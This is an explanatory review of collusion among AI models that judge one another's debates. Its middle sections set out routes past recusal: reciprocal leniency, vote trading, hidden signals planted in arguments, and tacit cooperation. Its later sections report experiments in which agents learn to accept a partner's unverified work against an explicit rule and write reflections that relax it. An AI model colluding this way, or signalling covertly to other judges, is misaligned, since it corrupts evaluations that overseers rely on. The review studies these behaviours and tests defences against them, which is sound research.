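# Collusion After Recusal When AI Models Debate and Judge One Another

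## How models judge each other's debates, and what recusal leaves open

AI debate is a method for checking answers that the checker could not easily work out alone. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question over several rounds, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) staged debates on ten scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some did worse.

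In that experiment, the researchers assigned each debater its position. Two copies of one model argued, and people or other models that did not debate judged them. In peer-judged debate, each debater writes the position it will defend, and the panel, the group of models whose votes or scores decide the debate, comes from the same pool as the debaters. A model may therefore debate an opponent and then judge that opponent's next debate.

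When models write their own positions, both sides may be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested debates in which models propose their own answers, and compared them with consultancy, where a single model argues its case to the judge. In six of eight comparisons with two proposers, judges reached accurate verdicts significantly less often under debate. By contrast, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate improved the judge's labels in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. That study used only code and logic puzzles so that a program could check every answer. No such check exists for an open question, such as whether a city should close its centre to cars. The panel's verdict is the only result, so if a judge biases it slightly, there is no correct answer to compare it against.

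### Two committees of models

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest working example of peer-judged debate. It ranks chat models without human voters. An examiner model writes a question. One contestant answers it, and the other criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question about its weak points. They then swap roles, and in a third round they cross-examine each other. A committee of five models reads the whole exchange. Each judge writes a verdict for one side or for a tie, reads what the other judges wrote, and may then revise its verdict. A majority vote decides the result.

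In Auto-Arena, the models that debate also serve as judges. The five highest-ranked models from outside the debaters' families judge each debate, so GPT-4 does not judge a debate involving GPT-3.5. The first round ranks models by their scores on a standard knowledge test. After that, the ranking comes from debate results, so winning makes a model more likely to become a judge. Because the schedule also pairs models of similar rank, strong models tend to debate each other before panels of other strong models, while low-ranked models face judges whose debates they will seldom judge.

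Auto-Arena's ranking of 15 models had a 92.14% rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes. This is good evidence against wild misjudgment by the committee but weaker evidence against small favours, since a correlation of that size still allows a typical gap (root mean square) of about 1.7 places between a model's two ranks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether judges favoured models that would later judge them.

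*Language Model Council*, by a different group (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), gave every contestant a vote. Twenty models from eight organisations jointly wrote 100 dilemmas about conflicts between people. Each model answered all of them and then judged the whole council's answers, including its own, so there was no recusal. There was also no debate, because contestants never replied to one another. Judges instead compared each answer with that of one fixed reference model, in both orders. Every member therefore made 200 judgments on every other member, which gave them about as much power over one another as a design could create. VentureBeat describes a similar weekend project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI answer a query and then review one another's answers.

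Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested the effect of bad judges by adding simulated members to the council, and found that larger councils were less affected by them. But the simulated members voted at random. Random votes tend to cancel out as a panel grows, while votes that two members cast in each other's favour do not, so the finding gives little reason to think that larger councils would also withstand collusion.

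### Self-preference, family preference and the recusal rule

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than other judges do. In the Language Model Council, 12 of the 20 models scored themselves higher than the council did, though the overall ranking stayed much the same without the self-graded comparisons. Family preference is the same tendency towards models from the same developer or the same base model. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates the two separately. Family preference can appear even when no judge sees its own output, as *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found in all four families it tested.

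Both definitions must compare judges with other judges because a strong model family wins votes from related and unrelated judges alike. A judge that usually votes for models from its own family may be right. Only a comparison with unrelated judges' votes on the same answers can show how much of that support is extra.

Hiding names does not seem to be enough to solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked their own family's work higher even with all names removed. One plausible reason is that judges find text from their own family easy to predict, and Awuni and colleagues found that this predictability was associated with much of the extra support. Earlier work reviewed in *UDA* (2025) found that when real names were shown, larger models favoured their own answers less and smaller models favoured theirs more.

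Recusal avoids these problems by restricting who judges instead of what the judge sees. A model may not judge a debate in which it or a member of its family argues. *League of LLMs* (2026) had eight models grade one another and found that scores within the OpenAI family were higher than the rest, which gives an idea of what the rule prevents.

The recusal rule only stops a model from judging debates that involve its own family, and in every other debate the judge counts as neutral. But a judge that is ranked against the debaters has a stake in many of those results too. It benefits when a close rival loses, which is a conflict of interest even if the judge acts alone. It also benefits if the models that later judge it are lenient, and some of those models are debating in front of it now.

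### Six families, fifteen debates

A small tournament shows how much opportunity for collusion remains after recusal. Six model families, A to F, each enter one debater. Every pair debates once, which makes 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 debates, and each family argues in five of them. Recusal bars the two debating families from judging, which leaves four. Three of those four are chosen at random as judges, and a debater needs two of their three votes to win.

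Consider how often A judges B. B argues five times. When B meets A, A stands aside. B's other four debates are against C, D, E and F, and in each of them A is one of four eligible families competing for three seats, so its chance of a seat is 3/4. The expected number is

4 × 3/4 = 3.

On average, A therefore judges three of B's five debates, and B likewise judges three of A's. The chance that A is never drawn for a panel judging B is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. The chance that each judges the other at least once is (255/256)², a little over 99%, and this holds for any two families in the tournament.

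Every family has followed the recusal rule by not judging itself, but the two families in each of the 15 pairs can still expect to have power over each other's results.

Adding families does not change the number of B's debates that A can expect to judge. With *n* families, B has *n* − 2 debates that do not involve A, and in each of them A is one of *n* − 2 families eligible for three seats. The expected number is therefore (*n* − 2) × 3/(*n* − 2) = 3. In a tournament of twelve families, A would still expect to judge B three times, though out of eleven debates instead of five.

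Model families that judge each other's debates have an opportunity to trade favourable votes, but they may not gain from doing so. When family A votes for family B, it also votes against B's opponent, whose family will probably judge A as well and could vote against it in return. Whether favouring B is worth that risk depends largely on how often a single vote changes the panel's verdict.

### Four routes past recusal

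Collusion here means judging that breaks the rules or departs from honest assessment in a way that helps the models involved. It can happen in four ways.

**Reciprocal leniency** occurs when two models each judge the other more gently than the arguments deserve, because the other does the same. Suppose B's case against C rests on a figure that B never supports, and A, as judge, lets it pass. When B judges A's debate against D, it overlooks a similar gap in A's case. The two models don't need to have agreed to this, but each must be able to recognise the other and have some reason to expect leniency in return, most obviously a memory of how the other has judged before.

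In **vote trading**, models exchange particular votes across debates. E votes for F in F's debate with A, and F votes for E in E's debate with B, regardless of how well anyone argues. To agree on this beforehand, E and F need a communication channel. They can trade without one if votes are published, because F can see that E voted for F last week and vote for E in return.

**Hidden signals.** A hidden signal is information in ordinary-looking text that only the intended reader notices (the technical name is steganography). For example, D could begin its closing statement with a remark about the tides, which A takes as D's signature even though the organisers have removed every name. Recusal cannot prevent this, because the signal is in the argument itself and judges have to read the arguments. But the two models need a shared convention, and it is not obvious how models from separate developers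 would arrive at one. A also needs a reason to favour D, since the signal only identifies it.

**Tacit cooperation** is coordination without messages, which can arise from shared defaults or from watching each other's past behaviour. For example, if A and B are the first two entrants on a list, each might treat the other as the obvious partner because it expects the other to do the same. Reciprocal leniency can also develop tacitly, so the two categories overlap, but "tacit cooperation" emphasises how the judges came to cooperate rather than the lenient judging itself.

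| Route | Repeated contact | Memory | Knowledge of who is arguing | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal leniency | Yes, each must judge the other | Usually, of the other's past judging | Yes | No |
| Vote trading | Yes, at least two debates | Yes, of the deal or the favour | Yes | Only for an explicit deal |
| Hidden signal | Not to send one; yes for a return favour | Of the convention | No, the signal can supply it | Yes, the argument itself |
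| Tacit cooperation | Only if it grows from past behaviour | Only if it grows from past behaviour | Yes, to favour a particular partner | No |

Of the conditions for trading favours, memory is the one existing designs most clearly lack. A language model retains nothing between calls unless someone supplies it. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rely on this when they let models grade themselves, and expect that organisers may have to disable self-grading once models retain their earlier answers. The same caution applies to favours, because an agent that keeps notes between debates has a memory, as does a model whose prompt includes the table of past votes or one that its developer trains further on tournament results.

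In Auto-Arena, a judge's prompt contains the current debate, with the contestants labeled A and B, and doesn't mention the judge's own debates. The judge later sees the other judges' verdicts too. It therefore has little basis for trading favorable verdicts, unless a debater reveals its model family through its style or a planted phrase. This is some reassurance about Auto-Arena as it was run, but much less about a league of agents with persistent memory and public standings.

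Model A may vote for model B three times without colluding, either because B argued better each time or because the two models share a taste or blind spot that nobody coordinated (correlated error). Suppose the organisers barred B from every panel that judges A. A judge that favoured B in exchange for future votes would lose its reason to do so, while an honest judge, or one with an uncoordinated fondness for B's style, would vote as before. The voting record alone doesn't show how A would vote under that rule, so a high rate of mutual support is weak evidence of collusion.

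The other is that opponents in a single debate may go easy on each other. B and C might each hold back their most damaging criticism, leaving the panel with a weaker exchange to judge. This can happen without any agreement between them. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument partly because models tuned for truthfulness might otherwise drift towards a shared position. Unlike colluding judges, who misreport the evidence, these opponents weaken the evidence itself. Better rules about who sits on the panel do not help, because even a perfectly honest judge can only weigh the arguments that the debaters make.

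## When trading leniency pays: the incentive argument

A favourable vote helps a debater only when it changes the verdict. Economists who study vote trading in committees start from the same fact. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) credits this point to the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams, who showed in 1973 that two voters can both gain from a swap only if each hands over a pivotal vote, one that decides an outcome.

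### What one guaranteed vote is worth

Suppose the debaters in the six-family tournament are evenly matched, and honest judges vote independently and are as likely to back one side as the other. B then wins half of its debates. Now suppose A sits on the panel and votes for B whatever the arguments. B needs only one of the other two votes. Both other judges vote against it with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so B's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

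Three times out of four, A's favour makes no difference. It matters only if the other two judges split and A would honestly have voted for B's opponent. If each honest judge backs B with probability *p*, the favour adds

2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)²

to B's chance of winning. The first part is the chance that the other two judges split, and the second is the chance that A's honest vote would have gone the other way. At *p* = 1/2 this comes to 25 percentage points. It peaks at almost 30 points when *p* = 1/3, so a favour is worth most to a debater that is somewhat weaker than its opponent. At *p* = 0.9 it is worth less than 2 points. Correlated error also lowers the value, because judges who share tastes seldom split. If the other two judges agreed in 80% of evenly matched debates instead of half, the favour would add 10 points instead of 25.

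A judges three of B's five debates on average, so B can expect 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 extra wins, which raises its expected total from 2.5 to 3.25. If B favours A in return, A gains the same amount. The 15 debates still have only 15 wins between them, so the partners' 1.5 extra wins come from the other four families, which lose 0.375 each.

These figures assume that the other four families keep judging honestly. If C responds by voting against A whenever it judges A, its votes exactly offset B's, and A is back to 2.5 expected wins. The other four could also pair up, C with D and E with F, which would return every family to 2.5 expected wins.

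The verdicts would still get worse. Suppose one side argues better and each honest judge spots this 70% of the time. An honest panel of three then reaches the right verdict 78.4% of the time. Now suppose the families form three trading pairs, and two families from different pairs debate. Half the time, both debaters' partners are on the panel and their votes cancel out, so the one honest judge decides. The rest of the time, only one partner is on the panel, and it votes for the debater it trades with regardless of who argued better. Overall, the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as a single honest judge.

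Research on committees has found a similar problem. In an example from Riker and Brams that Casella and Macé work through, three voters make three successive swaps over six proposals. Each swap benefits the two voters who make it but harms the third, and all three finish worse off than they started. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, models voters who trade with an anonymous partner whose preferences they don't know, and finds that trades typically harm the group. The votes in these models are supposed to reflect the voters' preferences, whereas a debate judge is not supposed to have a stake in the result, so there is even less reason to expect trading to improve it.

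### When it pays to return a favour

B's help gives A no immediate reason to help B. In any one tournament, A could accept B's votes and still judge B honestly, which game theorists would call defection. A has a reason to return the help only if B's future help depends on it.

The standard model of this situation is the repeated donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes as the most basic model of reciprocity. In each round, two players separately decide whether to pay a cost to give the other a benefit. Here a round is one tournament, and three quantities matter:

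- *g* is what a tournament's worth of favours gains the family that receives them.
- *c* is what those favours cost the family that gives them.
- *d*, the discount factor, is the weight a family gives to the next tournament relative to this one. If there is an 80% chance that the same two families will meet again, and a win then counts as much as a win now, *d* is 0.8.

Suppose A and B help each other until one of them fails to, after which neither ever helps again. A family that keeps to the trade gets *g* − *c* in every tournament. Its total, with later tournaments discounted, is

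(*g* − *c*) + *d*(*g* − *c*) + *d*²(*g* − *c*) + … = (*g* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

A family that cheats gets *g* once, pays nothing, and receives no help afterwards. Keeping to the trade is at least as good if (*g* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives *g* − *c* ≥ *g* − *dg*, which simplifies to

*d* ≥ *c*/*g*.

A family gives up *c* now to secure a favour next time that is worth *dg* today. The punishment does not have to last forever. The threshold is the same under tit for tat, where each family copies what the other did in the previous tournament.

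In the six-family tournament, *g* is 0.75 wins. If a family is rewarded only for its own wins, *c* may be zero unless something else, such as a penalty, raises it, because A's votes in B's debates don't affect A's own debates. Suppose the organisers take three wins from any family they catch trading, and catch one in twenty. Then *c* is 3 × 1/20 = 0.15 wins, and the trade holds if *d* is at least 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. If they catch one in four, *c* is 0.75 wins and *d* must be at least 1, so the trade fails for any family that discounts the future at all.

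The calculation also assumes that B notices when A stops helping. B can do this fairly easily if the organisers publish every vote, because an honest A would vote for B in all three debates only one time in eight, so B would usually see at least one vote against it. If they publish only verdicts, B has much less evidence. Losing all three debates would suggest that A had stopped helping, since this happens one time in eight when A judges honestly and one time in 64 when A helps. But in most tournaments B would win some debates and lose others, which is weaker evidence.

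### How the reward scheme changes the cost

Whether a favour hurts the giver's standing depends on what the organisers reward. B sits on three quarters of the panels that judge A against the other four families. A has a 3/4 chance of winning when B is there to help and a 1/2 chance otherwise, so its overall chance of beating any one of those families is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 11/16. Suppose a family passes if it wins at least three of its five debates. Mutual help then raises each partner's chance of passing from 50% to about 77%. Helping B does not lower A's own chance of passing, just as it would not lower A's expected reward if the organisers rewarded each win.

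If only first place counts, A and B compete for it, so helping B lowers A's own chance of winning. The table shows each family's chance of finishing first, calculated over all possible results of the 15 debates, with ties broken by lot.

| | A | B | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Both help | 33.4% | 33.4% | 8.3% |
| Only B helps A | 36.0% | 15.8% | 12.1% |

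Trading doubles each partner's chance of first place. A would do slightly better by taking B's help and giving none, but by less than 3 points, because B's extra wins are losses for C, D, E and F, which are also A's rivals. Receiving help raises A's chance by more than 19 points, so the trade holds if *d* is at least about 0.14. Rewarding only first place therefore weakens the incentive to trade but falls far short of removing it while all six families are in contention.

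Leniency toward B hurts A much more late in a tournament. If only A and B can still finish first, any increase in B's chance of winning lowers A's by the same amount, so *c* equals *g* and the threshold rises to 1. The same problem would arise in a design like Auto-Arena, which draws its judges from the top of the ranking, because a model's potential partners there are often its closest rivals.

Sumo wrestling shows how a threshold reward can affect results. In each tournament a wrestler fights 15 bouts, and winning at least eight guarantees a rise in the rankings. *Winning Isn’t Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) examined about 32,000 bouts fought between 1989 and 2000. It found that the eighth win was worth about 11 places, while other wins were worth about three. On the final day, wrestlers one win short of eight won about 25 percentage points more often than expected.

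When the same two wrestlers next met, the one who had won the crucial bout did about 10 points worse than in their surrounding matches. Those who had lost the crucial bout showed no such dip. Trying harder when more is at stake might explain the extra wins, but it does not explain the winners' later drop. The extra wins also disappeared in tournaments held during heavy press coverage of match rigging and when the opponent was in the running for a tournament prize, which is consistent with the argument about first place.

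A wrestler who throws a bout gives up about three places so that his opponent can gain about 11. If the opponent later returns the favour when it matters just as much, *c*/*g* is roughly 3/11, or 0.27. A debate judge can give up less than this by being lenient, because it isn't competing in the debate it judges.

### What the models would need

The argument makes two assumptions about the models. The first is that they carry something over from one tournament to the next, either a memory of past votes or a habit learned in training.

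Second, winning or losing must affect how the models judge. A model could read in its prompt that it is competing for a place in the rankings, or its developer could train it on tournament results. If a model's own results don't affect its judging at all, *g* is zero for that model, even if its developer wants it to win.

Training could meet both assumptions without any developer or model planning a trade. Suppose B already tends to favour models that have voted for it. A's developer enters several versions of A, which differ slightly in how they judge B, in a series of tournaments. The versions that vote for B get more votes back, so they win more often. The developer keeps the versions with the most wins and trains the next generation from them. After several generations, A may reliably favour B.

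This process would be slow and could easily fail to start. The number of debates a family wins in one tournament varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.1, more than the 0.75 wins at stake, so a developer would have to average over many tournaments to select reliably for the habit. A version that favours B also gains nothing unless B favours it in return. The pressure arises when the developer rewards the model for its total wins, because judging B leniently can then raise the model's own score. If the developer instead rewards the model only for the arguments it makes in each debate, and trains its judging separately on questions with known answers, favouring B brings no extra reward.

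### The folk theorem and its limits

The condition *d* ≥ *c*/*g* is a simple case of the folk theorem, a general result about games that the same players repeat indefinitely. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that with two sufficiently patient players, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the minimum the other could hold it to. Larger groups need an extra condition to ensure that players can be rewarded individually for punishing a cheat.

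The basic proof relies on a threat. Everyone follows the agreed plan until one player deviates, and the others then hold that player to its minimum payoff. If the player is patient enough, its later losses outweigh anything it gained by deviating. The threat also has to be credible, because punishing someone can hurt the punisher. In the trade between A and B, the threat is easily credible because the punishment is just a return to honest judging, and neither of them loses anything by judging the other honestly.

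The theorem allows many outcomes besides trading, so it does not predict that A and B will trade. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium when the discount factor is below 1/2. At 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including one in which both players cooperate until somebody defects, but defecting in every round remains an equilibrium. For A and B, defecting means judging honestly, so if each expects the other always to judge honestly, neither gains by being the first to offer a favour.

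Announcing an end date is not a dependable safeguard against trading. It should work if both models are certain to act only in their own interest. In the last tournament, A has no future help to protect, so it stops giving favours if they put it at any disadvantage. B expects this and stops one tournament earlier, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that even a small chance of facing an "irrational" player can make cooperation possible again for most of a long series. Such a player follows a fixed pattern, such as cooperating until somebody defects, even when doing so no longer benefits it. A model that had learned to return favours in training might be such a player.

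Hiding individual votes does not rule out trading either. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extends the result to players who see only public outcomes that depend partly on chance. Its main condition is that players can distinguish one player's deviations from another's from the outcomes. A and B seem to meet this condition when they trade only with each other, because B's results suffer if A stops helping, and A's suffer if B stops. The condition is harder for a larger ring to meet. If A and D sit on the same panel and have both promised B a vote, a verdict against B does not show which of them broke the promise.

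In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2004) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random. They took advantage of each other significantly less when they could expect more rounds. The sumo records are less clear. Duggan and Levitt found no significant link between winning a crucial bout and how often the two wrestlers had met in the previous year, which they used to estimate how often the pair would meet again.

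In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007) studied what people learn from playing many such games. As players gained experience, cooperation declined when it could not be an equilibrium, but grew only sometimes when it could. Their later survey of this research, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), also found that cooperation was more likely when it could be an equilibrium, but that most people would not necessarily cooperate even then.

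If models learn in a similar way, the threshold is more useful for ruling trading out than for predicting it. Organisers who raise *c*/*g* through penalties, or lower *d* by making the same families meet less often, can expect trading to die out once *d* is below *c*/*g*. If *d* stays at or above *c*/*g*, the incentives alone do not determine whether the models will trade or keep judging honestly.

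## Experiments in which two agents check each other's work

The closest experiments to reciprocal leniency use a simpler setting than debate, in which two AI agents do separate tasks and then check each other's work. The agents meet repeatedly, remember earlier rounds and receive a reward that depends on their verdicts, so the setting meets most of the incentive argument's requirements. But the agents do not argue against anyone, and they judge one piece of work at a time instead of choosing between two sides. Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced the setting in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), and two later papers build on it. All three are preprints, released before peer review.

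### The peer-verification game

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. Each episode has five steps:

1. Each agent does its own task with software tools and saves an answer. It may have to decide whether a piece of code has a bug, extract records from a text, or search a database. A raw log lists every tool call it made and every result.
2. The agents exchange messages over five rounds. No message may exceed 200 characters.
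3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Both agents see their reward and a review, which states whether each verdict was right.
5. Each agent writes a private reflection on why the episode earned that reward, and keeps it in memory for later episodes.

An agent may accept the other's work only if it has received the other's complete raw log. The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, while five messages carry about 1,000. Neither agent ever receives the full log, so the rule requires both to reject in every episode, however good the work is.

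The reward does not depend on whether the agents follow this rule. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth about the work, whichever of them gave it. But their instructions are to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so an agent that accepts work without the log breaks an explicit condition.

An episode counts as collusive in these papers if both agents accept without the log. The agents must break a rule, but they don't have to be doing each other a favour. Two agents that separately decide a summary is good enough would count as colluding, even if neither cares how the other judges it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shi and colleagues found collusion by this measure in 93.6% of trajectories (complete runs of the game) across ten models.

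That figure counts any run with at least one collusive episode. Luo and colleagues scored the public records of all ten models on the same ten task sequences, and the models differed widely in how often they colluded. Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of episodes, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, in 82%.

### Why the feedback favours acceptance

An agent that follows the rule has to reject, and the review usually marks that rejection as a mistake. Suppose Bob's work is correct with probability *p* and Alice has no log. Luo and colleagues compare what Alice can expect to earn from its verdict:

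- accepting earns 10*p*
- rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*)

Accepting earns more points on average whenever *p* is above 1/2. Qwen3.6-27B, the model Luo and colleagues later trained, solved about 87% of its tasks. At *p* = 0.87, accepting is worth 8.7 points and rejecting is worth 1.3. The gap grows with better partners, and at *p* = 0.95 accepting is worth 9.5 points and rejecting 0.5.

The ten models fit this account only loosely. The five that solved at least 88.5% of their tasks all colluded in at least 68% of episodes. But Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded most often while solving only 83.5% of its tasks, and Gemma 4 31B colluded least often while solving 86%. Models evidently differ both in how strongly the feedback pushes them to give up the rule and in how readily they give it up.

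Agents never collude in the first episode, and the untrained Qwen model first did so between the second and the sixth. The agents' private reflections record the change. By the fourth episode of one run, an agent had written "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted.

In the public records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode after 63.8% of such reflections and 11.4% of other reflections. For Claude Opus 4.6, these rates were 97.2% and 0%. The reflections may only record a change the feedback had already caused, so this pattern does not show that writing them makes agents more lenient.

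The verdicts also became nearly useless as checks. In Luo and colleagues' own runs with the untrained model, agents accepted 21 of 26 pieces of faulty work (81%) and 124 of 174 pieces of correct work (71%), so an acceptance gave no reason to trust the answer.

One possible remedy is to penalise agents for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues show why a fixed penalty eventually stops working. Let a right verdict earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, and let accepting faulty work cost a further λ points. Without the log, the expected rewards are

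accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

Accepting pays more as long as 2*p* > (1 − *p*)(2 + λ), which rearranges to

λ < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

The penalty must therefore exceed about 11 points at *p* = 0.87, 36 at *p* = 0.95, and 196 at *p* = 0.99. It has to rise because it applies only when the work is faulty, which happens less often with a better partner. Setting a huge penalty from the start creates a different problem in training, because a few rare events dominate the reward.

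### Training agents to keep the rule

PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it. A program checks whether the text of the complete log appears in the partner's messages, and the training reward depends on the result:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
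| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting beats accepting at every value of *p*, so there is no penalty to adjust as partners improve. Rejecting everything is not the best policy, because a correct verdict earns more when the log arrives. The agents never see this reward. They receive throughout the game's original feedback, which still marks most of their rejections as wrong.

Copies of one model played both agents in runs of six episodes. In some runs the channel was large enough for the log, so the model also practised accepting work after reading it. Each group of four runs used the same tasks. Training compared each step's score with the group's average for that step, then made the better-scoring steps more likely.

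Whether a step counted as better depended on its purpose. A verdict received its own reward from the table, a message received the average of the two agents' verdict rewards, and a reflection received the reward of the verdict that followed it. The steps of an agent's own task received a reward if its answer was correct. This last reward mattered because the same model did the work and judged it. When Luo and colleagues left it out, the model solved 80.8% of its tasks after four rounds of training, compared with 86.7% when they included it.

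The full training took 192 runs. On ten task sequences that the model had not trained on, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0% (one episode). The share of tasks solved hardly changed, going from 87.0% to 86.5%. The trained agents still wrote reflections that relaxed the rule after 32% of the rejections that the review marked wrong, down from 78% before training. But they then accepted in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the untrained agents.

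A trained agent also usually followed the rule when paired with an untrained one. It accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its untrained partner did so in 69.0%, about as often as before. One trained agent was enough to prevent most mutual acceptance.

These results come from one model in one game. The training also worked less well where the channel could carry the log. Agents there accepted without a complete copy in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%, although in many of these cases they had received most of the log or a reformatted copy. For debate, the more serious limit is that PROVE needs a check the agents cannot influence. Luo and colleagues note that it does not cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. For example, a program can confirm that a debater's quotation appears in the source it cites, but not that the quotation answers the opponent's objection.

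### What keeps agents accepting

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what happens to established collusion when its causes change. The study used code tasks, two rounds of messages and three models: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Two copies of a model played with the reward until both had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time, so that each history could be compared with itself. The study included 15 histories per model, 45 in all, and 1,325 runs.

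The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes. Cahyono removed memory when the reward stopped, without telling the agents about either change.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
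| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| No private reflections in memory | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| No reasons for past verdicts in memory | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| No past chat in memory | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| No memory at all | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 150 episodes per model, pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion, though not to continue it. One Gemini agent read the notice, reasoned "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and accepted anyway. GPT-6-Luna colluded less overall after the notice, but its collusion fell in only 8 of its 15 histories, so the drop may be due to chance.

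The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log, whether or not the work was correct, so it avoided the weakness of a penalty on faulty work alone. Accepting was now worth 10*p* − 10 points and rejecting 10(1 − *p*), so rejecting was worth more at any *p* below 1. Yet the unexplained penalty had no significant effect. The agents may have had little chance to notice the difference, because the partner's work was usually correct, and accepting correct work earned 10 − 10 = 0 points, the same as rejecting it. Rejecting earned more only when the work was faulty, and these runs lasted four episodes.

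Adding a message that named the violation worked much better in GPT-6-Luna, where collusion fell in all 15 histories. In the other two models, collusion stayed above 80%.

Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every history, but removing only one part of it often did not. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost the past chat, Gemini colluded less than half the time without it, and DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part was missing. Removing the reflections made little difference for any of the three models. Reflections may well matter when an agent first relaxes the rule, but by the time Cahyono saved the histories, the agents could find the same lesson elsewhere in their records.

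A small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that the agents learned to collude from the rewarded episodes in particular. Cahyono stopped the reward and let the agents remember only their last five episodes. They colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five, when they could no longer remember any rewarded episodes. With their full history, they colluded in 72% of episodes throughout. In this model, at least, remembering unrewarded collusion was not enough to keep the agents colluding.

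Cahyono took histories from before the first mutual acceptance, which consisted mostly of rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Almost all agents accepted immediately, so they could still respond to a change in the rule and were not simply repeating their previous verdicts.

Making it possible to follow the rule had the largest effect of any change that left memory intact. After a notice that messages could now carry complete logs, Cahyono planted faults in Bob's work for three episodes. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with no memory accepted none, so a history of collusion did almost no harm once the agents had proper evidence to judge.

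It is less certain how far collusion persists beyond code tasks. With five GPT-6-Luna histories on database searches, agents colluded in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when they were notified. Cahyono also selected only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, and pairs that took longer might have stopped colluding more easily.

### Replacing one of the agents

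A panel organiser who discovers two colluding judges might replace one of them. Cahyono tested this by wiping one agent's memory and leaving the other's intact. The new agent took over its predecessor's name.

After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted work without the log in any of the three models, so the collusion ended. The conversation alone did not teach the newcomer to break the rule. The agent that kept its memory continued to break it even without a partner that did the same, accepting unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

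With the reward still in place, the newcomers learned to accept for themselves. Cahyono counted collusion as having formed again once both agents had accepted in two further episodes. This happened within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one experienced agent, but in only 2 of 15 with two new agents. For Gemini, it happened in 13 of 15 runs with one experienced agent and 4 of 15 with two new ones. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, so an experienced agent could not increase the rate.

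Cahyono then brought in newcomers from a different model, a setup closer to a panel drawn from several model families. Collusion formed again in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new but came from the same pair of models. The rate depended heavily on the newcomer's model. A DeepSeek newcomer beside a Gemini agent colluded in all 15 runs, while a Gemini newcomer beside a GPT-6-Luna agent did so in 6 of 15. Earlier collusion sped up its return by a statistically clear margin in only two of the six pairings.

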